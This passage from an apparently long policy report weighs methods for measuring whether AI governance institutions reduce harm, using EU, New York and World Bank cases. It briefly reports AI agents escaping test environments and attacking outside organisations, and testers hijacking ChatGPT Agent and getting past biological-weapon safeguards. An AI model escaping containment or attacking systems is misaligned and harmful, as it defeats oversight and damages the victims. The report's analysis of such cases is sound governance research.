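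Studies found larger treaty effects when they measured from signing than from ratification, and no effect when they measured from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. But governments may equally sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the signature would coincide with an improvement it did not cause.

Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also tended to have larger effects, perhaps because large groups weaken the terms until everyone can agree. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, which models what environmental treaties could achieve if everyone obeyed them, rates a treaty higher when its members have a larger share of the world economy. Both findings can be true, since wide membership increases what a treaty could do but may reduce what its members are willing to promise. This evidence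 is a reason to expect little from a G20 compact on AI of the kind Andy Burnham wants if the text has no sanctions. The review didn't cover AI treaties, so it can't provide an estimate of the compact's effect.

### Comparing before and after

The Oslo-Potsdam method relies mostly on experts to estimate what would have happened without the institution. Other methods use real cases to approximate this.

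The simplest method, interrupted time series analysis, compares an outcome with its own earlier trend. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* applies it to worldwide cigarette consumption. The paper distinguishes the effect of tobacco control policies from the effect of the treaty that recommends them. Many of the policies clearly work, but this does not establish that the treaty reduced smoking. Likewise, good evidence that outside tests find weaknesses in AI models would not show that a particular institute made AI safer, because someone else might have run the tests.

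The method needs a long and fairly steady series of data from before the institution begins, and AI governance has almost none. Models changed so much between 2023 and 2026 that nobody could confidently extend a trend in incidents from one year to the next. Companies also anticipate rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, three years before its adoption, which gave developers time to adapt. A comparison that began on the day the rules took effect would count those early changes as ones developers would have made anyway.

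For 17 days, the UK AI Security Institute had no access to new American models. This period is weak evidence of what would happen without the institute's access, because it covers very few models and US agencies were reviewing them in the meantime. At best, the comparison would show what British tests add to American ones.

### Rules that start at different times

A stronger design compares jurisdictions that adopt a rule at different dates. Researchers subtract the change in places without the rule from the change in places that have it. Suppose reports of AI-assisted fraud rise from 40 to 50 per 100,000 people in a country with a new regulator, and from 40 to 65 in similar countries without one. The estimated effect of the regulator is 15 fewer reports per 100,000 people. This estimate is sound only if reports in the first country would have risen as much as in the others had it not created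 the regulator.

A careless comparison can get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose two countries would each continue to have 100 incidents a year without a regulator, and a new regulator reduces them by 10 in its first year and by 30 in its second.

| Incidents | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, regulator opens in year 1 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Country B, regulator opens in year 2 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

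Between years 1 and 2, incidents fall by 10 in B and by 20 in A. An analyst who used A as the comparison for B would conclude that B's regulator caused 10 extra incidents. To avoid this, researchers must compare each country only with countries that have not yet adopted the rule.

The EU's AI Act is the same law in every member state, but the states are setting up their national enforcement authorities at different times. Researchers could compare complaints about AI in hiring or welfare across countries as these authorities open, although the countries that moved first may also have the best administrations.

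For the most advanced models, the main obstacle is that developers operate globally. A company that changes a model to satisfy the EU will often release the changed version everywhere. Users in countries without the rule then benefit as much as Europeans do, so the estimated effect is zero however much good the rule did. The design therefore suits harms that depend on local users of AI, such as employers and public agencies, much better than the safety of the models themselves.

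### Thresholds and substitute countries

Laws often apply only above a certain size, so researchers can compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it. The EU AI Act, as adopted, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and it imposes extra duties on the developer. Models just above and just below that threshold should be nearly identical apart from those duties.

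Comparing models just above and just below a computing threshold requires many models near the threshold, and developers must not be able to choose which side theirs fall on. Neither condition holds for large AI models. Developers train only a few close to any threshold in a given year, and they decide how much computing power to use. Training methods also improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

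Developers' choices can still be informative. If about seven models would fall just below the threshold and seven just above it without the law, but researchers find twelve below and two above, the law has probably influenced developers, though perhaps only to avoid its duties. A rule on AI in recruitment that applied to employers with at least 50 staff would be a much better test, since thousands of firms have between 40 and 60 employees and few would dismiss people to escape an audit.

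If only one country has an institution, researchers can build a substitute for it, called a synthetic control, from a weighted mixture of others. They choose the weights so that the mixture matches the country's record before the institution began. Suppose that a mixture of 50 percent country X, 30 percent Y and 20 percent Z matches Britain's incident rate for several years, and that the three later have rates of 70, 80 and 50. The estimate for Britain without its institute is

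0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 69

and if Britain's actual rate is 54, the estimated effect is a reduction of 15.

To check that such a gap isn't chance, researchers repeat the calculation for every comparison country, as if it had founded an institute too. If Britain has the largest gap among 21 countries, the probability of that by luck alone is 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. With ten countries, it could not be lower than 10 percent. The main obstacle is the lack of comparable incident records from before 2023, when the first institutes opened. The method would also fail for the United States, because it is home to most of the leading developers and no mixture of other countries resembles it.

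### Inspecting at random

Random assignment removes most of these difficulties, because chance makes the two groups alike. AI regulators could copy the design of Olken's experiment in Indonesia, where raising the chance that road projects would be audited reduced theft. A national authority could draw lots to decide which employers, hospitals or banks it inspects this year, then check a sample of both the inspected and uninspected organisations in the same way a year later.

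The experiment needs enough firms to detect an effect. If 30 percent of firms break a rule and inspections would reduce that to 20 percent, researchers need about 290 firms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Europe has far more than 580 users of high-risk AI systems, but there are perhaps a dozen developers of the most advanced models worldwide, too few for an experiment to detect even a large effect.

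A safety institute that tests models for many kinds of weakness could choose at random which findings its staff follow up with the developer after a month. If developers fixed a larger share of those weaknesses than of the others, the difference would show how much follow-up adds. The institute would have to exclude the most dangerous weaknesses, because it could not responsibly leave them to chance, so the result might not apply to the cases that matter most.

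Regulators may dislike random inspection because it sends staff to firms that nobody suspects. But it also shows how common violations are across all firms, which might persuade them to use it. Inspectors who visit only suspicious firms will find a high rate of violations and learn nothing about the others.

### Following one decision

Because there are few developers, the most practical method is often to study a single decision closely. In process tracing, researchers start by listing possible causes of, say, a delay to a model's release, then work out what evidence each would have left.

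Evidence counts only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent belief that an institute's report caused the delay. The developer publicly thanks the institute, which it would do with a probability of 0.9 if the report had caused the delay and 0.6 if it had not. The analyst's belief rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

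An internal engineering record that cites the report as the reason for the delay is much stronger evidence. If the chance of finding such a record is 0.6 when the report caused the delay and 0.05 when it didn't, finding one would raise the belief that the report caused the delay from 30 to 84 percent. Most published evidence about AI institutions is weak, like the thank-you note, and the records that could provide stronger evidence belong to companies that have no duty to share them.

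Governments hold useful records too. An inquiry that obtained drafts of Burnham's 30 November statement could check whether his four principles were in them before the AI Security Institute's letter reached him.

Interviews are easier to get. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, a study of a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad, relied on informants in four rich countries. Eleven months after the code was adopted, and again after four years, most informants said it had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. Their answers are fairly persuasive because officials have little reason to deny a success. Praise from people who depend on an institution would be less persuasive. Helm and Sprinz complain that process tracing leaves too much to the individual researcher's judgement. Having a second researcher read the same documents independently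 would partly address this.

Institutes could make their own effects easier to trace. Before reading an institute's report, a developer could deposit a dated list of the weaknesses it already knew about and planned to repair before release. If the institute reports ten weaknesses and seven are on the list, the report can have prompted at most three repairs. The developer might pad the list, so an outsider would have to check the planned repairs against the developer's engineering records. The list would also miss any effect of expecting the test, since developers may search harder for weaknesses when they know outsiders will look.

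### Harm that never happens

Deterrence is one such effect, and ordinary enforcement statistics measure it poorly. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 firms, and each one-percentage-point rise in the chance of inspection leads two more firms to obey a rule.

| Chance of inspection | Firms breaking the rule | Average number caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 80 | 8 |
| 25 percent | 50 | 12.5 |
| 40 percent | 20 | 8 |

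The weakest and strongest regulators both catch eight firms, although 60 fewer firms break the rule under the strongest. A rating based on fines would score them equally and put the middling regulator first. If inspectors choose firms at random, researchers can distinguish the weakest from the strongest by counting inspections, because eight violations in ten inspections indicates a higher violation rate than eight in forty. To estimate how many firms would obey with no regulator, researchers could assign firms different chances of inspection, tell each firm its chance, and see how behaviour changes as the chance falls towards zero.

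It is even harder to detect whether an institution prevents rare disasters. Suppose the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent without an institution, and an effective one would halve it to 1 percent. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 82 percent if the institution does nothing and 90 percent if it works. After ten such years, someone who began 50 percent confident that the institution works would be about 52.5 percent confident. It would take about 295 years without a catastrophe for that evidence alone to favour the view that it works by 20 to 1. One catastrophe would not prove that the institution had failed either, since it would lower the same person's confidence only from 50 to 33 percent.

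Researchers can do better by breaking the disaster into steps that happen often enough to measure. The 2 percent risk might consist of a 50 percent chance that someone attempts an attack with a model, a 40 percent chance that the model's safeguards fail, and a 10 percent chance that the attack then succeeds:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02

Testers can attack safeguards thousands of times in a week, so they can find out whether the chance of failure has fallen from 40 to 20 percent. If it has, and nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 1 percent.

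Other things may well change. If half of the attackers whom the stronger safeguards stop turn to an unprotected model, the overall risk falls only to 1.5 percent. The other two probabilities are also much harder to estimate than the probability that safeguards fail, because they depend on people who hide their intentions. The stronger safeguards count in an institution's favour only if the developer would not have built them anyway, and the best evidence on that is the dated lists and engineering records for individual releases.

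## What is known about the effects of AI governance institutions so far?

Researchers have hardly begun to use these methods on AI governance institutions. The best evidence so far comes from a few cases, most of which cover only one or two of the steps between an institution's powers and reduced harm.

### Policies on paper

Most of the available data show only that a policy exists. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics, maps the countries with a national AI strategy but cautions that the map shows governments' intentions, not how well they have carried them out.

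The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, sees a similar weakness in how governments check their own use of AI. Its researchers wrote in the May 2026 report *Measuring Up* that "there is little evidence about whether governance interventions are achieving their intended aims" (cited in Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). Evaluators tend to check whether an organisation has published principles, completed a risk assessment or adopted a governance tool. The institute wants them to check, among other things, whether oversight reduces harm, protects people's rights and builds public trust. It also wants more independent audits because many organisations assess themselves.

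Public trust is an awkward measure of effectiveness. Patients may trust a hospital's AI because the hospital publishes reassuring reports about it, even if the reports are inaccurate. Harm is the better measure, but a public body has to identify the AI systems it uses before anyone can count the harm they cause.

New York City has had trouble with that step. State auditors criticised the city's reliance on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report, in March, had documented a record number of tools. That could mean agencies were using more AI or reporting it more honestly.

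### The EU AI Office's first months

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers than most AI governance institutions, but a short record of using them. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Office could only approach them informally (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and restrict market access. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

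The Office began with the mildest of these powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Providers of the models with the greatest potential for harm got extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose model providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then.

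Incidents that the companies themselves disclosed were a harder test. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai.

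The EU AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. It then sent the companies formal requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on reporting by Euronews. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January.

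The Office may have no power over these incidents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers them, because the Act exempts research and both breaches happened during testing. Some think the breaches could still count as failures of risk assessment. If the Act doesn't cover them, the Office would score highly on a rating based on its statutory powers even though those powers didn't reach two of the year's most alarming incidents.

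So far this is evidence that powers lead to activity. The best sign of influence dates from before the Office could compel anyone. Earlier in 2026 the Commission was pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking capabilities worried European officials. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it had access if needed once the Office's powers began in August. Stan reported that Anthropic agreed in June, after months of requests. The timing suggests that the company was anticipating the law. But OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its new models, which may have made it embarrassing for Anthropic to refuse.

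Capacity and delays will limit what the Office can achieve soon. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to the Yicai article. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*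 (2026) acknowledges that enforcement depends on member states giving these authorities enough resources.

The postponement gives evaluators time to record how employers, hospitals and banks use AI before the rules apply. Without that baseline, nobody will be able to tell in 2029 what the rules changed.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check each tool for race and gender bias every year, and the employer must publish the results and tell job applicants about the tool.

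In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent).

The city's rules cover only software that plays a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, may have decided that its software falls outside the law, or may not use such software. The investigators couldn't tell which, a situation they call "null compliance." Nobody knows how many employers the law covers, so the compliance rate can't be calculated.

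| Employers in the sample that the law covered | Share of them that posted an audit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 391 | 4.6% |

The published audits can't show whether hiring is fair. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the audits investigators found reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them and published no audit.

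The office of the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, then audited the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and in December 2025 called its enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department handled complaints badly and did little to look for violations on its own initiative.

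The most informative part of the audit was the state auditors' review of cases the department had already checked. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that among 32 companies the department found one instance of non-compliance and the auditors found 17 potential ones. If each of the 17 was at a different company, the apparent violation rate was 53 percent, compared with the department's 3 percent. Some of the potential violations might not survive a legal challenge, but a rating based on the department's count would have shown nearly perfect compliance.

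Most of the 18 audits were probably published because of the law, since few employers would publish a yearly bias audit unless a law required it. Other employers may have stopped using a tool to avoid the trouble. But none of this shows whether employers now discriminate less. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, and repeating his check on a new sample of companies would show whether its enforcement had improved.

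### Scores for voluntary promises

No agency enforces voluntary commitments, so outside researchers have scored companies on them. By July 2024, 16 companies had made promises to the White House on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights, the parameters of a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent.

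The average score on weight security was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. A company might protect its weights well but say little about how, because the details would help a thief. The scores measure disclosure, which is easier to check than compliance but can differ from it a great deal.

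The scores also describe a single moment, so they don't show what the companies did because of their promises. OpenAI's high score, for example, partly reflects practices it already had. It had outsiders test GPT-4 and published a long account of the model's risks in March 2023, four months before it signed.

The promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 suit a before-and-after comparison better, because they had a deadline. Signatories agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google did so a few days before Seoul. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first half of February 2025, and xAI published a draft. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline, so the commitment very probably influenced when these companies published, and perhaps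 whether they published at all.

Publishing a framework is a modest step. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. No company scored above 35 percent. Like Wang and colleagues, Stelling and colleagues did not compare what a company did before and after it signed. A researcher could try this with safety testing by recording how many days each company spent testing its models, and who did the testing, for releases before and after the summit. Companies publish some of these facts, but not consistently.

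### Faults that testers found and developers fixed

Safety institutes can point to more specific changes. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each publicly described what the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found in the companies' systems.

The American testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can operate a computer for its user. They combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

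The British testers attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons and sent the company more than a dozen reports. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses in its software and addressed others by training its filters on the attacks. Anthropic described a method of getting round its safeguards that led it to restructure them.

These accounts are probably the best public evidence that an AI governance institution has changed what a developer did. They describe a specific fault and its repair, which makes them much stronger than a general acknowledgment. It is uncertain how long the faults would have lasted otherwise. If OpenAI's own staff would have found the two flaws after 60 days, the American tests removed about 59 days of exposure. That prevented harm only if an attacker would have found the flaws in those 59 days.

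The companies also chose which cases to publish, so readers know that some of the British reports led to fixes, but not how many did or how serious the remaining weaknesses were. The peer who told the House of Lords that a developer had released a model despite the institute's findings may have been describing a case the companies left out.

Neither government appears to have published an evaluation of how often developers fix the weaknesses its institute finds. Such an evaluation would not need new powers. The UK institute already knows what it reported to each developer, and it could test the next version of a model for the same weaknesses. The parliamentary committee that opened an inquiry in October could ask for the total numbers reported and fixed, without company names.

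### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outsiders can check a developer's account of itself only if somebody sees the internal evidence. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had unusually close access to such evidence in 2026. From 12 August to 29 October it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

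METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. It was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the models were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff also disagreed with one another to some extent.

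The more important result for governance concerns Anthropic's public reports on the risks of its own models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions.

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had "not yet" doubled research speed. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but "not yet" gave readers a more reassuring impression than the private text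 did.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

METR published both assessments on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that METR had some influence. However, Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede METR's point. Companies about to sell shares also have legal reasons to disclose such things.

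METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other people can't fully check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a serious reason because helping rivals go faster could itself increase risk.

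The published evidence supports a less certain conclusion than METR's. The estimated speed-up from Anthropic's benchmark scores is 1.9 times, but it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Readers can conclude that progress has probably sped up, but they need to trust METR to believe that its pace has doubled. They also need to trust METR's judgement that there is no clear bottleneck to further progress, because Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full evidence.

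METR's work is good evidence that access lets outsiders find fault with a company's account of itself, but weaker evidence that their criticism changes the company's behaviour. METR also concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. A simple count of criticisms would therefore make Anthropic look less honest than a developer that gives outsiders no access, much as openness may have lowered the Netherlands' score in the Global Index on Responsible AI.

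### Counting AI incidents

Incident counts come closest to measuring harm, the last link in the chain. The AI Index for 2026 reports 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story. Editors decide whether the event qualifies and group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD runs a separate monitor that uses software to find such events in news coverage.

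Both methods depend on journalists. A faked video of a politician is very likely to reach the database. When a hiring tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, her case is unlikely to be recorded, because she probably never learns that software made the decision. These counts therefore miss almost all the harms that New York's law is meant to prevent.

The number of recorded incidents equals the number of harmful events times the share that somebody records. Neither factor is known, so recorded incidents could rise from 233 to 362 whether harmful events increased, decreased or stayed the same. The figures below are invented, except for the recorded totals, and AI use is set at 100 in 2024.

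| What happened | Use of AI | Harmful events | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 2024 | 100 | 2,330 | 10% | 233 |
| People used AI more | 155 | 3,620 | 10% | 362 |
| Reporting improved | 100 | 2,330 | 15.5% | 362 |
| Use tripled and each use became safer | 300 | 3,620 | 10% | 362 |
| Harm fell and reporting doubled | 100 | 1,810 | 20% | 362 |

In the last two rows, governance may have worked well. When use triples and harmful events rise by only 55 percent, the number of harmful events per use falls by almost half. In the bottom row, harm has fallen by more than a fifth even though the published count has risen.

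Governance can improve incident reporting. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to report incidents and protects whistleblowers, and the EU AI Office now has a whistleblower channel. If these measures work as intended, the number of recorded incidents should rise at first.

The counts also depend on what the editors treat as one event. The agents that escaped in the summer breached four organisations, and a database could record this as two incidents, one for each developer, or as four, one for each victim. Each entry would count equally, whether it recorded these breaches, a chatbot's embarrassing answer to a customer or a catastrophe.

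Incident databases are more useful for studying particular kinds of failure than for judging whether governance is working. An inspector can look up how earlier AI agents escaped from test environments and check whether a developer has closed those routes. To judge governance by incident counts, researchers would need to know how much people use AI, how serious each incident was, and roughly what share of incidents goes unrecorded. They could estimate that share by searching company records, court files and insurance claims for incidents that never reached the news. Without that estimate, researchers can't tell whether the 129 extra incidents in 2025 reflect more harm.

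## Who makes the ratings, and how do the rated respond?

An index can pass every statistical audit and still mislead, because its makers may have reasons to want a particular result and the governments they rate may learn to raise their scores without governing any better. Recalculating the scores with other weights does not reveal either problem. The best-documented case of both is the World Bank's Doing Business index, which compared how easy it was to start and run a business in different countries.

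### A ranking that governments cared about

The World Bank published the first full Doing Business ranking in the report's 2006 edition, and the index eventually covered 190 economies. With few exceptions, it rewarded any policy that cut the time or money firms spent following rules. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization objected that it left out the effects of deregulation on workers.

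The World Bank chose to rank countries in its Ease of Doing Business index because it wanted them to compete. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) quotes a 2005 staff paper that compared the ranking to sport, where "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". Governments did compete, and by 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the index to plan reforms. Vladimir Putin wanted Russia to climb from 120th place in 2011 to 20th in 2018, and Indonesia's president wanted his country to rise from 109th to 40th.

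*The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, lists three other well-known indices that used Doing Business data, including the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index.

### Seven places for China

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital. Chinese officials had complained that China's rank, 78th, did not reflect its reforms. China was about to fall to 85th in the next edition because, although it had improved, the countries around it had improved more.

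The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what happened next. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. They found that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked for a trial calculation that added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons but asked for other ways to raise China's rank.

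After a manager had approved the report for printing, the team's leaders looked for marks they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries. They changed three, including the credit China got for a law on secured loans, which experts disagreed about. China's score rose by almost one point out of 100, and its rank returned to 78th.

No robustness test would have detected this, because such tests only reprocess the marks they are given. An honest expert might have given the new marks, and the new rank matched the previous year's.

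For the 2020 edition, the team changed Saudi Arabia's data so that it overtook Jordan as the most improved country. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the index measured, and a good result would have made the advice look worth the money. The team also left out three of Azerbaijan's reforms on the orders of Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index, who thought the government had influenced the firms that supplied the data. His staff had checked and confirmed the reforms, and the Bank had no written rule for such cases, though his suspicion may have been right. According to BusinessWorld, an internal audit found that managers had pressured nine of 15 staff to manipulate data in the two editions.

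Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her (IMF, 2021). The fund's board declared full confidence in her after a review that did not conclusively show she had acted improperly (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*). Djankov denied revising the 2018 edition. Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim ordered the changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of wrongdoing.

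The World Bank (2021) ended the index on 16 September 2021, the day it released the investigation.

### What the successor changed

The Bank's replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores regulations, public services and the conditions firms meet in practice, but the first edition had no overall score or ranking, according to Site Selection's *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version*. In *Implementation Gaps Hinder Business Climate in 50 Economies* (2024), the World Bank promises public access to the raw data and calculations so that anyone can reproduce the results. The Bank also limits what governments may discuss with the team and publishes the schedule of one-to-one meetings between them.

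These changes would probably have helped in 2017, but less than they seem to. Anyone reproducing the ranking from the altered data would also have put China 78th. The rules on meetings restrict governments, but the pressure to alter the data came from the Bank's own managers.

Dropping the overall rank removes the number that people most wanted to change, but journalists can easily make a new one. After the second edition came out in December 2025, The New Times ran the headline *Rwanda takes top spot in Africa's 2025 business rankings*.

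### Do rankings change policy?

Doshi and colleagues tried to establish whether governments reform because of a ranking. They used three kinds of evidence, each with different weaknesses.

The first comparison was between countries with and without a reform committee. From 2007 to 2014, countries with a committee made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. Countries with a committee also gained more from each reform, about 1.03 places against 0.55. This suggests that the committees picked reforms that would raise the score, although they may have carried out better ones. Countries keen on reform may also have been more likely to set up a committee, and the Bank had no record of when each committee began.

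The second test used data on starting a business in 134 countries to check for a break in 2006, when the full ranking began. Four measures improved faster from then on, but only two still showed a break after allowing for the existing downward trend. The cost of starting a business fell by about an extra 5 percent and the number of procedures by about an extra 2 percent, and both results are borderline statistically significant. However, the Bank had been publishing ratings since 2002, so some governments had probably begun to respond before 2006.

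The third test was an experiment in which Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the same four economic facts about India without naming the country. One group also read that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. The investors then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there.

Investors who saw a rank of 30th scored 1.13 points higher than those who saw 130th. Those who saw no rank scored 0.98 points higher than those who saw 130th, but this gap fell to 0.59 and was no longer clearly significant after adjusting for the investors' backgrounds and where they thought the country was. A rank of 30th was hardly better than no rank. A bad rank therefore seems to hurt a country more than a good rank helps it, at least when investors know little else about the country. The experiment measured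 what investors said they would do, with no money at stake.

India shows how a government can respond. Narendra Modi promised to raise the country from around 130th to 50th in the Bank's ranking, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, a government department published 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators. The central government then scored Indian states on a 98-point plan, which made them compete with one another. Officials also lobbied the Bank for a better score. India later climbed 30 places in one year, and Modi used the rise against his opponents.

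### Reform for the score

A government's motive does not determine whether a reform is real. India, for example, planned to cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. Founders benefit if they can register in a day, even if ministers cared only about the ranking, but not if the law promises one day and the office still takes a month.

Such gaps were common. Doshi and colleagues cite a study that found Doing Business, which mostly recorded formal rules, was largely unrelated to what firms told the Bank in surveys. Firms in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones.

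Goodhart's law describes the general problem. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The usual modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Doshi and colleagues compare the reforms to teaching to the test, in which teachers drill pupils on what an exam covers and neglect the rest of the subject.

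Suppose, for example, that 30 of 100 countries have named an AI regulator, and that 24 of those regulators inspect companies. An index maker who can't observe inspections could reasonably give points for naming a regulator, since 80 percent of the regulators inspect companies. To earn the points, 50 more countries then name a regulator, but only five of the new regulators inspect companies.

| | Before the index | After the index |
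|---|---|---|
| Countries with a named regulator | 30 | 80 |
| Countries whose regulator inspects | 24 | 29 |
| Share of named regulators that inspect | 80% | 36% |

The index did some good, because five more countries now inspect companies. But the number of named regulators grew by 50, and although every mark in the index is correct, readers can now learn much less about a country from the fact that it has named a regulator than they could before.

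### Cheap and costly indicators

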